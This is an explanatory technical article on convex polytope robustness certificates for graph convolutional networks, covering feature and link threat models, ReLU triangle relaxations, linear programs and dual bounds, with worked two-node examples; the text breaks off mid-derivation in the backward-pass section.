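# Convex polytope certificates for graph convolutional networks, from feature and edge attacks to graph edit distance

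## What does it mean to certify a prediction made by a graph convolutional network?

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between some of them. Each layer averages the vectors of linked nodes, multiplies the result by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function. GCNs are typically used for tasks such as sorting scientific papers by subject and detecting fraud. An attacker who edits a few features or links near a node can often change the label that the network assigns to it. A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit within stated limits changes the label of a particular node. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first such certificates for GCNs. Its method encloses all the outputs an attacker could cause in a polytope, a region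 with flat sides, and checks that the prediction holds everywhere inside.

### Labelling papers in a citation graph

The standard task is node classification, where some nodes have known labels and the network predicts the others. One example is Cora, a graph of 2,708 machine learning papers with 5,429 citation links. NetSet, a collection of graph datasets, describes each paper by a vector of 1,433 zeros and ones, each showing whether a particular dictionary word occurs in the paper. The labels are seven subject classes. Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced the usual form of the GCN in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They trained it on every paper's word vector, all the citation links, and the labels of only 20 papers per class.

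Stack the word vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$ and set $H^{(1)} = X$. Each layer then computes

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\hat{A}\, H^{(l-1)} W^{(l-1)} + b^{(l-1)}\right).$$

The weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned during training. In the hidden layers, $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In the last layer, $\sigma$ is the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order.

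The graph enters the network only through the message-passing matrix $\hat{A}$. Each node first gets a self-loop, so that a paper's own vector counts towards its average, and $d_v$ is the number of links at node $v$, including the self-loop. The entry for linked nodes $v$ and $u$, including $v = u$, is $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$, and all other entries are zero. Equivalently, $\hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $\tilde{D}$ is the diagonal matrix of the $d_v$. Suppose a paper has two neighbours, one with no other links and one with eleven links in total. Then $d$ is 3 for the paper, 2 for the first neighbour and 12 for the second, and their weights are 1/3, about 0.41 and 1/6. These sum to about 0.91 rather than 1, so the result is not exactly an average. The neighbour with more links gets less weight, and adding a link at either end of an existing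 link changes the existing link's weight.

Averaging helps because papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reported an accuracy of 0.80 for a two-layer GCN and 0.56 for an ordinary two-layer network that ignores the links.

The same averaging also means that an attacker can change a node's label without touching that node. In a network with two averaging steps, the scores of a target node combine the hidden vectors of its neighbours, and each of those combines the word vectors of that neighbour's own neighbours. The label therefore depends only on what lies within two hops, which lets Zügner and Günnemann cut the matrices down to that neighbourhood before they compute a certificate. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) call an attack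 that leaves the target untouched an influencer attack, and give the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the classification of another account that the fraudster does not control.

### What the attacker may change

In an evasion attack, the attacker edits the input at prediction time, when the network's weights are already fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker edits the data before training, so the edits can also change the weights. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that this distinction is less clear on citation graphs, because the unlabelled papers are already in the graph during training. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) raise another problem with that setup in *EvA*, which is that a network that has seen the whole clean graph could reach perfect robustness by memorising it. They therefore train on one part of the graph and test on the rest. The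 polytope certificates take the trained weights as given and cover evasion. Poisoning attacks need different certificates, such as those in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026).

A proof about "all attacks" needs an exact list of them. The threat model is that list, the set of changed inputs that the attacker may produce. For word features Zügner and Günnemann use

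$$\mathcal{X}_{q,Q} = \left\{\tilde{X} \in \{0,1\}^{n \times D} : \|\tilde{X}-X\|_0 \le Q,\ \ \|\tilde{X}_v - X_v\|_0 \le q \text{ for every node } v\right\},$$

where $n$ is the number of nodes in the neighbourhood, $D$ the number of words, and $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that differ from zero. In words, the attacker may flip at most $Q$ entries in total (the global budget) and at most $q$ at any one node (the local budget). Certificates for images usually allow a tiny change to every pixel instead, often below 0.1. With zeros and ones that would forbid everything, since the smallest possible change is 1.

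Certificates can also cover changes to links. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) divides links into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot change, and "fragile" ones, which the attacker can add or remove, again within a local and a global budget. Later work gives different edits different weights and measures their total as a graph edit distance.

These sets may not describe a real attacker. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, warns that a real adversary may not be able to rewrite arbitrary links. Zügner and colleagues thought a budget alone allowed too much, so they also required the edited graph to keep a similar distribution of node degrees. A certificate that covers more edits than the attacker can make still holds against that attacker, though fewer nodes will be certified. A threat model that is too narrow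 is worse, because the attacker can make edits that the certificate doesn't cover.

That leaves the prediction itself. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class, and the prediction holds while every margin is positive. Write $f_t(\tilde{X})_y$ for the score of class $y$ at target node $t$, before the softmax, and $y^*$ for the predicted class. The worst case against rival $y$ is

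$$m_t(y^*, y) = \min_{\tilde{X} \in \mathcal{X}_{q,Q}} \left[ f_t(\tilde{X})_{y^*} - f_t(\tilde{X})_y \right].$$

If this minimum is positive for every rival class, no allowed edit changes the label. With seven classes, each node has six such minima, and certifying its prediction means proving that all six are positive. Most of the method depends on not needing their exact values. A certified prediction can still be wrong, because the proof only rules out a change of label.

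### Why failed attacks and brute force settle nothing

The obvious way to test a margin is to attack the prediction by searching for an allowed edit that makes the margin negative. Any such edit proves that the node is not robust and serves as a non-robustness certificate. If the attack finds none, the node may be robust, or the attack may have been too weak to find one.

The evidence on graphs suggests that defences have looked robust because the attacks used to test them were weak. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues picked seven popular defences before running any experiment and designed attacks for each one with full knowledge of how it worked. All seven were much less robust than their own papers had reported, and some did worse than a plain GCN. One of them, SVD-GCN, replaces the adjacency matrix with a low-rank approximation,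 which happens to filter out most of the links that the 2018 attack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed an attack biased towards links the filter lets through, and accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

Even the stronger attacks of that period did much less damage than was possible. Most of them follow gradients, so they treat a link as something that can be 40% present. A gradient also describes one flip at a time, while two flips together may have the opposite effect. In July 2025 Akhondzadeh and colleagues replaced gradients with a genetic algorithm, which recombines sets of link flips and keeps those that cause the most errors. On average it cut accuracy by about 11% more than the best earlier attack, so figures based on the earlier attacks had overstated the networks' robustness.

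The ambiguity remains. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* reports an attack that had little effect on its ensemble of networks, and attributes this partly to the attack targeting a single GCN. Certificates are also still scarce. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) leaves them out of its comparison because most of the defences it covers have none.

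Could one just check every allowed input? Cora-ML, a citation graph of 2,995 papers that Zügner and Günnemann use, has 2,879 word features. The number of ways to flip exactly 12 of them at a single node is

$$\binom{2879}{12} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{32}.$$

At a billion inputs per second, this would take about $2 \times 10^{16}$ years, more than a million times the age of the universe. If the attacker can spread the same 12 flips over a neighbourhood of 30 papers instead of a single node, the number of possible inputs rises to about $3.6 \times 10^{50}$. For attacks on links, $k$ fragile links give $2^k$ possible graphs if no budget limits how many can change.

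### Sound and complete verification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a set at once. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes three answers it can return: "holds", "fails" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns "holds". It is complete if it never returns "unknown" and returns "fails" only when the property fails. A verifier that doesn't meet this second standard is incomplete, usually because it works with an approximation.

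Soundness matters more than completeness, because an incomplete verifier leaves some nodes undecided, while an unsound one gives false guarantees, which defeats the purpose of certification. The scoring rules of the field's annual competition reflect this priority. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer.

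Complete verifiers exist for graph networks. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) encodes the network and the attacker's options as exact constraints, then uses a solver to search for an edit that changes the prediction. If the solver proves that there is none, the node is robust. Exact verification can be slow because it is NP-hard for neural networks in general, and no known method is fast on every instance.

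The polytope certificates are sound, so every prediction they certify is robust, but incomplete, so they can fail to certify a robust prediction. Giving up completeness makes them faster to compute. Zügner and Günnemann sort nodes into three groups. The first contains nodes the method proves robust. The second contains nodes it proves non-robust by finding an allowed edit that gives a negative margin when the edited input is run through the real network. Thezird contains the remaining nodes, for which the method proves neither.

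Proofs that a certificate is sound usually treat the network as a mathematical function of real numbers, but the program that runs it rounds those numbers. Ladner and colleagues point out that such numerical details can change the result for a case extremely close to the boundary. They won't change it when the margin is 0.3, but they might when it is 0.0000001.

### Convex sets, linear programs and their duals

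A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set (Bertsekas, 2010). A disc is convex, but a ring is not. The set of word vectors is not convex either, because each entry must be 0 (word absent) or 1 (word present), and the midpoint, 0.5, is not allowed. A convex polytope is the set of points that satisfy a finite number of linear inequalities. Minimising a linear function over a polytope is a linear program. Such problems are tractable even with many variables, partly because any local minimum is also a global minimum.

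Every linear program has a partner, the dual, and a small example from *Convex Optimization Notes* shows what it does. A student needs at least 6 units of research progress and 9 units of course preparation this week. An hour of research work yields 2 units of the first and 1 of the second, at a strain of 5. An hour of course work yields 1 and 2, at a strain of 4. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ hours of each, the student wants to

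$$\text{minimise } 5x_1 + 4x_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x_1 + x_2 \ge 6,\quad x_1 + 2x_2 \ge 9,\quad x_1, x_2 \ge 0.$$

One hour of research and four of course work meet both requirements at a strain of 21. Doubling the first inequality and adding the second gives $5x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 21$. Every permissible week satisfies both inequalities, so its strain is at least 21. The weights 2 and 1 are enough to prove this bound. Finding the best such weights is the dual problem. The weights must be nonnegative, and the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the combined inequality must not exceed those in the strain function.

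Suppose instead that both weights are 1, with no attempt to find the best ones. The sum is $3x_1 + 3x_2 \ge 15$, and since hours are never negative, the strain is at least 15. This bound is weaker than 21 but still valid. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, in *Convex Optimization*, give the general rule, called weak duality, that every allowed choice of weights yields a lower bound on the true minimum, even when the original problem is not convex. For a linear program with a finite minimum, the best weights give a bound equal to that minimum. But a bound of 15 is enough to show that the strain is above zero, and certification likewise needs only the sign of the worst-case margin.

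What a GCN computes under attack does not form a polytope, so the method puts a larger one around it. Features may take any value between 0 and 1, and a few linear inequalities stand in for each ReLU. Enlarging the set can only lower the minimum, since every real outcome is still in it and some impossible ones have joined. Hence

$$\text{dual value} \;\le\; \text{minimum over the polytope} \;\le\; \text{true worst-case margin} \;\le\; \text{margin under any one attack}.$$

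If any lower bound on the worst-case margin is positive, the node is robust. If an attack makes the margin negative, the node is not robust. If the lower bounds are negative and no attack succeeds, the node stays undecided, possibly only because the polytope includes too many points that no allowed attack can produce.

For example, suppose that under every allowed edit two hidden units take either the values (0, 2) or the values (2, 0), and that the margin is $h_1 + h_2 - 1$. The margin is 1 in both cases, so the node is robust. A polytope that only requires each unit to lie between 0 and 2 is a square, and it includes the corner (0, 0), which no edit can reach. The margin at that corner is −1, so the verifier returns "unknown". Adding an inequality that both real outcomes satisfy, such as $h_1 + h_2 \ge 1.5$, removes the corner and raises the minimum margin to 0.5, which is enough for a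 certificate.

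## How does a polytope enclose everything an attacker on node features can cause?

The polytope method comes from work on images. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) considered an attacker who may change every pixel of an image by at most a small amount ε. The scores that the network can then produce form a set they call the adversarial polytope. This set is not convex in a network with several layers, so Wong and Kolter used linear inequalities to enclose it in a larger convex set, the outer polytope, and looked for the lowest margin there. Ehlers had used the same inequalities in 2017, but as one step in an exact verifier that searches through cases. Wong and Kolter dropped the search, which let them handle much larger networks. For a classifier of handwritten digits trained with their method, they proved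 that no attack with ε = 0.1 could push the test error above 5.82%.

Zügner and Günnemann kept the outer polytope and adapted it to an attacker who flips binary features at many nodes at once. The budgets change the calculation most. In the image setting, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker pushes a hidden unit as low as possible by moving every pixel the full ε in the direction that lowers the unit. With a local budget $q$ and a global budget $Q$, the attacker can make only some of the flips, so computing a bound requires finding the ones that do the most damage.

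### A two-node example

A graph with two nodes is small enough to work through by hand. Nodes $t$ and $u$ share a link, and $t$ is the target. Each has degree 2 once its self-loop counts, so every entry of the message-passing matrix is 1/2. The nodes have three features:

$$x_t = (1,0,0), \qquad x_u = (1,1,0).$$

The hidden layer has two units and no offsets. Feature 1 has weights (4, −2) into the two units, feature 2 has (2, 0), and feature 3 has (−2, 4). Both nodes average the same two word vectors, so they end up with the same hidden vector $(h_1, h_2)$, and the second round of averaging leaves it unchanged. There is one rival class, and the margin against it is

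$$h_1 - h_2 + 0.5.$$

Unit 1 thus counts for the predicted class and unit 2 counts against it. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for the inputs to the two ReLUs, also called pre-activations. Averaging and multiplying by the weights gives

$$z_1 = 2(x_{t1}+x_{u1}) + (x_{t2}+x_{u2}) - (x_{t3}+x_{u3}),$$
$$z_2 = -(x_{t1}+x_{u1}) + 2(x_{t3}+x_{u3}).$$

Without any edits, $z = (5, -2)$. The ReLU turns this into $h = (5, 0)$, and the margin is 5.5.

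Now let $q = 1$ and $Q = 2$, so that the attacker may flip one feature at each node. These are the possible flips:

| Flip | Change in $z_1$ | Change in $z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove feature 1 from $t$ or $u$ | −2 | +1 |
| Add feature 2 to $t$ | +1 | 0 |
| Remove feature 2 from $u$ | −1 | 0 |
| Add feature 3 to $t$ or $u$ | −1 | +2 |

Each node has four options (no flip, or one of three flips), which makes 16 allowed inputs. Running the network on all of them shows that the lowest margin is 1.5, so the node is robust. A real citation graph has too many allowed inputs to run them all, so the certificate has to prove robustness without checking each one.

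### Cutting the graph down

The first step is to cut the matrices down to the neighbourhood that can affect the target. Let $L$ count the layers with the input as layer 1, so that a GCN with one hidden layer has $L = 3$, and let $\mathcal{N}_k(t)$ be the set of nodes within $k$ hops of $t$, including $t$ itself. The final averaging step needs only the row for $t$ and the columns for $t$ and its neighbours, and each earlier step reaches one hop further. In general the step from layer $l$ to layer $l+1$ uses

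$$\dot{A}^{(l)} = \hat{A}_{\,\mathcal{N}_{L-1-l}(t),\ \mathcal{N}_{L-l}(t)}\,,$$

where the first subscript selects rows and the second selects columns. (The 2019 paper prints both indices one hop too large, although its text describes the smaller matrices.) The input keeps only the rows of $X$ for nodes in $\mathcal{N}_{L-1}(t)$.

The cut does not change the result. It comes after the degree normalisation, so a neighbour with eleven links keeps the weight based on all eleven, even if most of them lead out of the neighbourhood. The cut leaves a smaller network to verify and fewer places where the attacker could usefully apply the budget, though in the two-node graph there is nothing to cut.

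### Bounds on the hidden units

The next step is to find pre-activation bounds, a lower limit $R$ and an upper limit $S$ on the input to each hidden unit under any perturbation the threat model allows. The ReLU relaxation depends on these bounds, so a certificate can be trusted only if they are correct.

For the first hidden layer the exact limits are easy to find, because the input to a unit is a weighted sum of the features. Take unit $j$ at node $m$, and write $[w]_+ = \max(w, 0)$ and $[w]_- = \max(-w, 0)$. Flipping feature $d$ at node $n$ can raise the unit's input by

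$$g_{nd} = \hat{A}_{mn}\left( (1 - X_{nd})\,[W_{dj}]_+ + X_{nd}\,[W_{dj}]_- \right).$$

Adding an absent word raises the input if its weight is positive, and removing a present word raises it if its weight is negative. Any other flip has $g_{nd} = 0$ because the attacker would not make it. Zügner and Günnemann keep the $q$ largest gains at each node, pool them, and add up the $Q$ largest in the pool. The upper limit $S_{mj}$ is the unedited input plus this sum. Swapping $[\cdot]_+$ and $[\cdot]_-$ in the formula and subtracting the resulting sum from the unedited input gives the lower limit $R_{mj}$.

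In the example, unit 2 starts at −2. At each node the attacker could raise it by 1 (by removing feature 1) or by 2 (by adding feature 3). With $q = 1$ only the 2 survives at each node, and with $Q = 2$ both survivors count, so the upper limit is −2 + 4 = 2. No flip lowers unit 2, so its lower limit is −2. Unit 1 starts at 5. Removing feature 1 from both nodes takes it down to 1, and adding feature 2 to $t$, the only flip that raises it, takes it up to 6. Hence

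$$z_1 \in [1, 6], \qquad z_2 \in [-2, 2].$$

These limits are the tightest possible for each unit, because the flips that produce each one form an allowed attack. Computing them for every node of the graph takes time proportional to $h(ND + Eq)$, where $h$ is the number of hidden units, $N$ the number of nodes, $D$ the number of features and $E$ the number of links.

The separate limits on the two units aren't enough to prove that the margin stays positive. The margin is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$, unit 1 is at least 1 and unit 2 is at most 2, so the limits only guarantee a margin of at least −0.5. But the two limits belong to different attacks. Reaching $z_1 = 1$ requires removing feature 1 from both nodes, and reaching $z_2 = 2$ requires adding feature 3 to both. Together these changes take four flips, and the attacker has two.

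*Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (Chen, Marussy and colleagues, 2024) gives another two-node case where intervals fail, this time because they bound the two class scores separately. The scores are 2.5 and 1.5, and the attacker can flip one feature. Intervals allow the higher score to fall to 1.5 while the lower one rises to 2, which would change the predicted class. But most of each score is the same expression in the features, and it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference therefore can't fall below 0.5, so the predicted class can't change.

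The problem gets much worse in deeper networks. Wong and Kolter took a network with random weights, four hidden layers and two outputs, and compared the range its first output could reach with the range computed from layer-by-layer intervals. The output could only reach values from 1.81 to 1.85, but the intervals gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47.

### Bounds in later layers

With two or more hidden layers, the later ones need limits too. Their inputs are no longer binary, so ranking flips doesn't work directly, and Zügner and Günnemann use interval arithmetic instead. To get a unit's upper limit, they multiply each positive weight by the upper limit of its input and each negative weight by the lower limit. For the unit's lower limit, they swap the two input limits.

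They adapted this rule from Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, who left the offsets out of their formulas to keep the notation simple but included them in their experiments. The formula printed in the 2019 paper has no offsets either, and it feeds the limits on a ReLU's input into the next layer as if they were limits on its output. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, print a version with both corrections. In the notation used here it reads

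$$R^{(l)} = \dot{A}^{(l-1)}\left( [R^{(l-1)}]_+ [W^{(l-1)}]_+ - [S^{(l-1)}]_+ [W^{(l-1)}]_- \right) + b^{(l-1)},$$
$$S^{(l)} = \dot{A}^{(l-1)}\left( [S^{(l-1)}]_+ [W^{(l-1)}]_+ - [R^{(l-1)}]_+ [W^{(l-1)}]_- \right) + b^{(l-1)}.$$

The certificate can be wrong if the limits are not clipped at zero. Suppose a node has no links and one of its units always has an input between −3 and −1. The unit's output is then always 0, which is outside that interval. If a unit in the next layer adds 0.5 to this output, its input is always 0.5. But the printed formula puts the upper limit on the first unit's output at −1, so the verifier would treat the second unit as permanently off when it is permanently on.

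The error in the printed formula doesn't affect the experiments in the 2019 paper, because all of its GCNs have a single hidden layer. The ranking method gives the limits for that layer, and the output layer needs no limits because it has no ReLU. A deeper network needs the corrected formula.

### Putting a triangle around the ReLU

Each hidden unit has an input $z$ and an output $h$, and it falls into one of three cases depending on the limits $R$ and $S$ on $z$.

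If $R \ge 0$, the ReLU's input is never negative, so $h = z$. If $S \le 0$, the ReLU always outputs zero, so $h = 0$. Both equations are linear, so the relaxation represents these units exactly. In the example, unit 1 has limits 1 and 6, so $h_1 = z_1$.

If $R < 0 < S$, the unit is unstable. The graph of the ReLU over $[R, S]$ has a bend at zero, and no single linear equation describes it. Wong and Kolter replace the bent line with the smallest convex set that contains it, which is a triangle with corners at $(R, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(S, S)$. Three inequalities describe this triangle:

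$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{S}{S-R}\,(z - R).$$

The last is the straight line from $(R, 0)$ to $(S, S)$. The output $h$ is now a separate variable, and for a given $z$ it can lie anywhere between the true ReLU value and this line.

Unit 2 of the example is unstable, with limits −2 and 2. The slope of its upper line is 2/4, and the inequality becomes

$$h_2 \le \frac{z_2}{2} + 1.$$

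At $z_2 = -2$ this forces $h_2 = 0$, and at $z_2 = 2$ it forces $h_2 = 2$, both correct. At $z_2 = 0$ the real output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 1.

### The linear program

One obstacle is left, since the features still have to be 0 or 1. Zügner and Günnemann let each entry of $\tilde{X}$ take any value between 0 and 1, and replace the count of changed entries (the L0 norm) with the total amount of change (the L1 norm):

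$$\hat{\mathcal{X}}_{q,Q} = \left\{ \tilde{X} \in [0,1]^{n \times D} : \|\tilde{X} - X\|_1 \le Q,\ \ \|\tilde{X}_v - X_v\|_1 \le q \text{ for every node } v \right\}.$$

For a matrix of zeros and ones, the two norms of the change are equal, so the binary points of the new set are exactly the matrices in the original threat model. The relaxation adds only fractional matrices between them, which would let an attacker remove half of one word and add half of another. The constraints are linear because each entry can change in only one known direction, so the size of the change is $\tilde{X}_{vd}$ if the word was absent and $1 - \tilde{X}_{vd}$ if it was present.

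Now everything fits together. For predicted class $y^*$ and rival class $y$, the linear program is

$$\text{minimise} \quad Z^{(L)}_{t y^*} - Z^{(L)}_{t y}$$

over all $\tilde{X}$, $Z$ and $H$ such that

$$\begin{aligned}
& H^{(1)} = \tilde{X}, \quad \tilde{X} \in \hat{\mathcal{X}}_{q,Q}, \\
& Z^{(l)} = \dot{A}^{(l-1)} H^{(l-1)} W^{(l-1)} + b^{(l-1)} && \text{for } l = 2, \dots, L, \\
& H^{(l)}_{vj} = Z^{(l)}_{vj} && \text{if } R^{(l)}_{vj} \ge 0, \\
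& H^{(l)}_{vj} = 0 && \text{if } S^{(l)}_{vj} \le 0, \\
& (Z^{(l)}_{vj}, H^{(l)}_{vj}) \text{ lies in its triangle} && \text{otherwise},
\end{aligned}$$

with the last three lines applying to the hidden layers, $l = 2, \dots, L-1$. The constraints define the outer polytope. Each point in it is a full set of features, ReLU inputs and ReLU outputs.

Every run of the real network on a feature matrix allowed by the original threat model is a point of the polytope, because it satisfies all the constraints. The feature matrix belongs to $\hat{\mathcal{X}}_{q,Q}$. The averaging equations hold exactly because they are the network's own equations. Every ReLU input lies between its limits, so the point formed by the ReLU's input and output lies on the bent line and therefore inside the triangle. If $R$ or $S$ is wrong, this argument fails and a real run of the network can fall outside the polytope.

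### Where the slack comes from

In the two-node example the linear program is short enough to solve by eye. The margin is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.5$ with $h_1 = z_1$. To make the margin small, the program makes $h_2$ as large as its triangle allows, which is $z_2/2 + 1$. The relaxed margin is then

$$z_1 - \left(\frac{z_2}{2} + 1\right) + 0.5 \;=\; z_1 - \frac{z_2}{2} - 0.5.$$

By this measure, removing feature 1 from a node lowers the margin by 2.5, adding feature 3 lowers it by 2, and removing feature 2 from $u$ lowers it by 1. With one flip at each node, the worst choice is to remove feature 1 from both, which lowers the relaxed margin from 5.5 to 0.5. The margin is still positive, so the node is certified.

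The true worst margin is 1.5, so the relaxation has given away 1. The table compares the two margins for the unedited input and for the attacks that reach the true minimum:

| Edits | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Real $h_2$ | Real margin | Largest $h_2$ in the triangle | Relaxed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −2 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Remove feature 1 from both nodes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
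| Remove feature 1 from one, add feature 3 to the other | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Add feature 3 to both nodes | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

These attacks are equally bad in the real network, but removing feature 1 twice looks worst in the relaxed one because it brings $z_2$ to exactly 0, where the triangle is tallest. The relaxation is exact when $z_2$ is at either of its limits.

The polytope allows $h_2 = 1$ when the ReLU's input $z_2$ is 0 because a convex set that contains two points also contains the point halfway between them. The point $(z_2, h_2) = (0, 1)$ lies halfway between $(-2, 0)$, which comes from the unedited input, and $(2, 2)$, which comes from adding feature 3 to both nodes. Halfway between those two inputs, $z_1$ is 4 and the margin is 3.5. But the triangle constrains $h_2$ only through $z_2$, so the polytope also contains a point with $h_2 = 1$ and $z_1 = 1$, a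 combination that no attack or average of attacks produces. Raghunathan and colleagues made the same observation about linear programs for image classifiers, where the constraints on one hidden unit do not depend on the other units once the input is fixed.

The height of the triangle at zero is

$$\frac{|R|\,S}{|R| + S},$$

so the slack depends directly on the limits. Suppose one ignored the budgets and only used the fact that every feature lies between 0 and 1. The limits on $z_2$ would be −2 and 4, the triangle would have height 4/3 at zero instead of 1, and the relaxed margin would fall from 0.5 to about 0.17. The node would still be certified, but only just. Now keep the budget-aware limits and reduce $Q$ to 1. The upper limit on $z_2$ becomes 0, unit 2 is no longer unstable, and the program returns the exact worst margin, 3.5.

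Real networks have many such units, and early experiments on images showed that they can matter a lot. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues applied the linear program to two digit classifiers, each with 500 hidden units. The first had been trained by Wong and Kolter's method, and a typical input caused about 20% of its units to switch between on and off. The program failed to certify 22% of test images for this classifier. The second had been trained for a different kind of certificate, and 75% of its units switched. The program failed to certify 97% of images for it, although the attack they tried succeeded on only 15%.

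### Are the worst features always binary?

The solution to the two-node program removes whole words, even though the program was free to remove fractions of them. This is no accident. The relaxed margin $z_1 - z_2/2 - 0.5$ is a linear function of the features, so every flip does a fixed amount of damage, whatever else the attacker does. The best attack ranks the flips by damage, keeps the top $q$ at each node and spends the global budget on the top $Q$ of those. Every whole flip costs exactly 1 and the budgets are whole numbers, so the money never runs out halfway through a flip. (With unequal costs it can, and the optimum may then be fractional.)

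With the ReLUs relaxed, the minimum over continuous features equals the minimum over binary ones in the example and in any GCN with one hidden layer whose unstable units all count against the predicted class. This is not true of every GCN, although Zügner and Günnemann state it as a general theorem and their conference poster concludes that continuous features add no further relaxation error.

The exception arises when an unstable unit counts in favour of the predicted class. The program then wants the unit's output to be low, and two lower lines limit it, $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. Together they make a bend, and a function with a bend can have its minimum in the middle. Take a single node with no links and one feature $x$, which the attacker may flip. Let the two hidden units have inputs $2x - 1$ and $x$, and let the margin be

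$$2h_1 - h_2 + 0.25.$$

The margin is positive at both binary values, 0.25 at $x = 0$ and 1.25 at $x = 1$, so the node is robust. At $x = 1/2$ the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 1/2, and the margin is −0.25. Over binary features the relaxed ReLUs would give a certificate, since the triangle is exact at both ends. The linear program gives no certificate because it also allows $x = 1/2$.

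The published proof has a small gap. It replaces the two lower lines with a single line through zero, $h \ge \Omega z$, picks the best slope $\Omega$ between 0 and 1, and constructs a binary attack that is optimal against that line. In the one-node example, the best slope is 1/4 and the margin is then −0.25 for every $x$, so $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ are both optimal for this simplified problem. But the line gives the first unit an output of −1/4 at $x = 0$ and 1/4 at $x = 1$. The two original inequalities rule out both values, so the binary attack is not optimal for the linear program.

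The polytope still contains every real outcome, so a positive minimum margin still proves that a node is robust. Some robust nodes may stay undecided, however, because the relaxation also allows fractional changes, such as flipping half a word. For any fixed choice of slopes, the original argument is correct, because the relaxed margin is then linear in the features and whole flips are enough to reach its minimum.

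Chen and colleagues, who use the same two budgets, build their verifier on a fixed choice of this kind. For each unstable unit, they keep only the lower line that encloses the smaller area, which is $h \ge z$ if $S$ is at least as large as $|R|$ and $h \ge 0$ otherwise. This enclosure is larger than the triangle, with an area of 4 instead of 2 for unit 2 of the two-node example. But it lets their verifier find the worst features by ranking flips instead of solving a linear program. The larger area would make no difference in the two-node example, because unit 2 counts against the predicted class and only its upper line matters.

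Solving the full linear program is possible but slow. For a neighbourhood of 30 papers in Cora-ML, each with 2,879 word features, the program has 86,370 feature variables, and the hidden layer adds more. With seven classes, each paper needs six such programs. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about five minutes per image to solve linear programs of this type on a four-core computer in 2018. Zügner and Günnemann avoid the solver by working with the dual.

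## How can the worst case be bounded without solving a linear program?

In the scheduling example, weights of 2 and 1 on two inequalities were enough to prove that the student's strain was at least 21. The linear program for a GCN has thousands of inequalities, but any permissible weights still give a valid lower bound on the margin. Good weights are harder to find quickly. Wong and Kolter showed that a single backward pass through a ReLU network, from the scores to the input, produces them. Zügner and Günnemann extended this pass to graphs and worked out what the two budgets add to it.

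### One line for each unstable unit

In the two-node graph, replacing $h_2$ with its upper line, $z_2/2 + 1$, left a linear function of the features. The dual makes this kind of substitution at every unstable unit.

If a higher output lowers the margin, the substitute is the upper line, $\frac{S}{S-R}(z-R)$. If a higher output raises the margin, the danger is a low output, and the triangle has two lower lines, $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$. The dual mixes them. For any $\Omega$ from 0 to 1,

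$$h = (1-\Omega)\,h + \Omega\,h \;\ge\; (1-\Omega)\cdot 0 + \Omega z = \Omega z,$$

so a single line through zero with slope $\Omega$ can stand in for both.

Wong and Kolter reach the same result by giving every inequality its own multiplier, as duality requires. At the optimum, a multiplier is positive only if its inequality holds with equality. Except at a corner, a point of the triangle cannot lie on both the upper line and a lower line, so either the upper line has a positive multiplier or the lower lines do. $\Omega$ is the fraction of the lower lines' total multiplier that goes to $h \ge z$.

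### The backward pass

After the substitution, the bound on the margin is linear in the inputs of the last hidden layer. Those inputs are linear in the outputs of the previous layer, where the same substitution applies. Repeating this down to the features requires tracking only the coefficients.

Let $\hat\Phi^{(l)}_{nj}$ be the amount by which the relaxed margin falls when the output of unit $j$ at node $n$ in layer $l$ rises by 1, and let $\Phi^{(l)}_{nj}$ be the same for the unit's input. Call these numbers sensitivities. A negative sensitivity means that the margin rises. At the last layer, $\Phi^{(L)}$ is −1 for the predicted class, +1 for the rival and 0 for every other class. From there the pass computes

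$$\hat\Phi^{(l)} = \big(\dot A^{(l)}\big)^{\top}\, \Phi^{(l+1)}\, \big(W^{(l)}\big)^{\top} \qquad \text{for } l = L-1, \dots, 1,$$

and in each hidden layer

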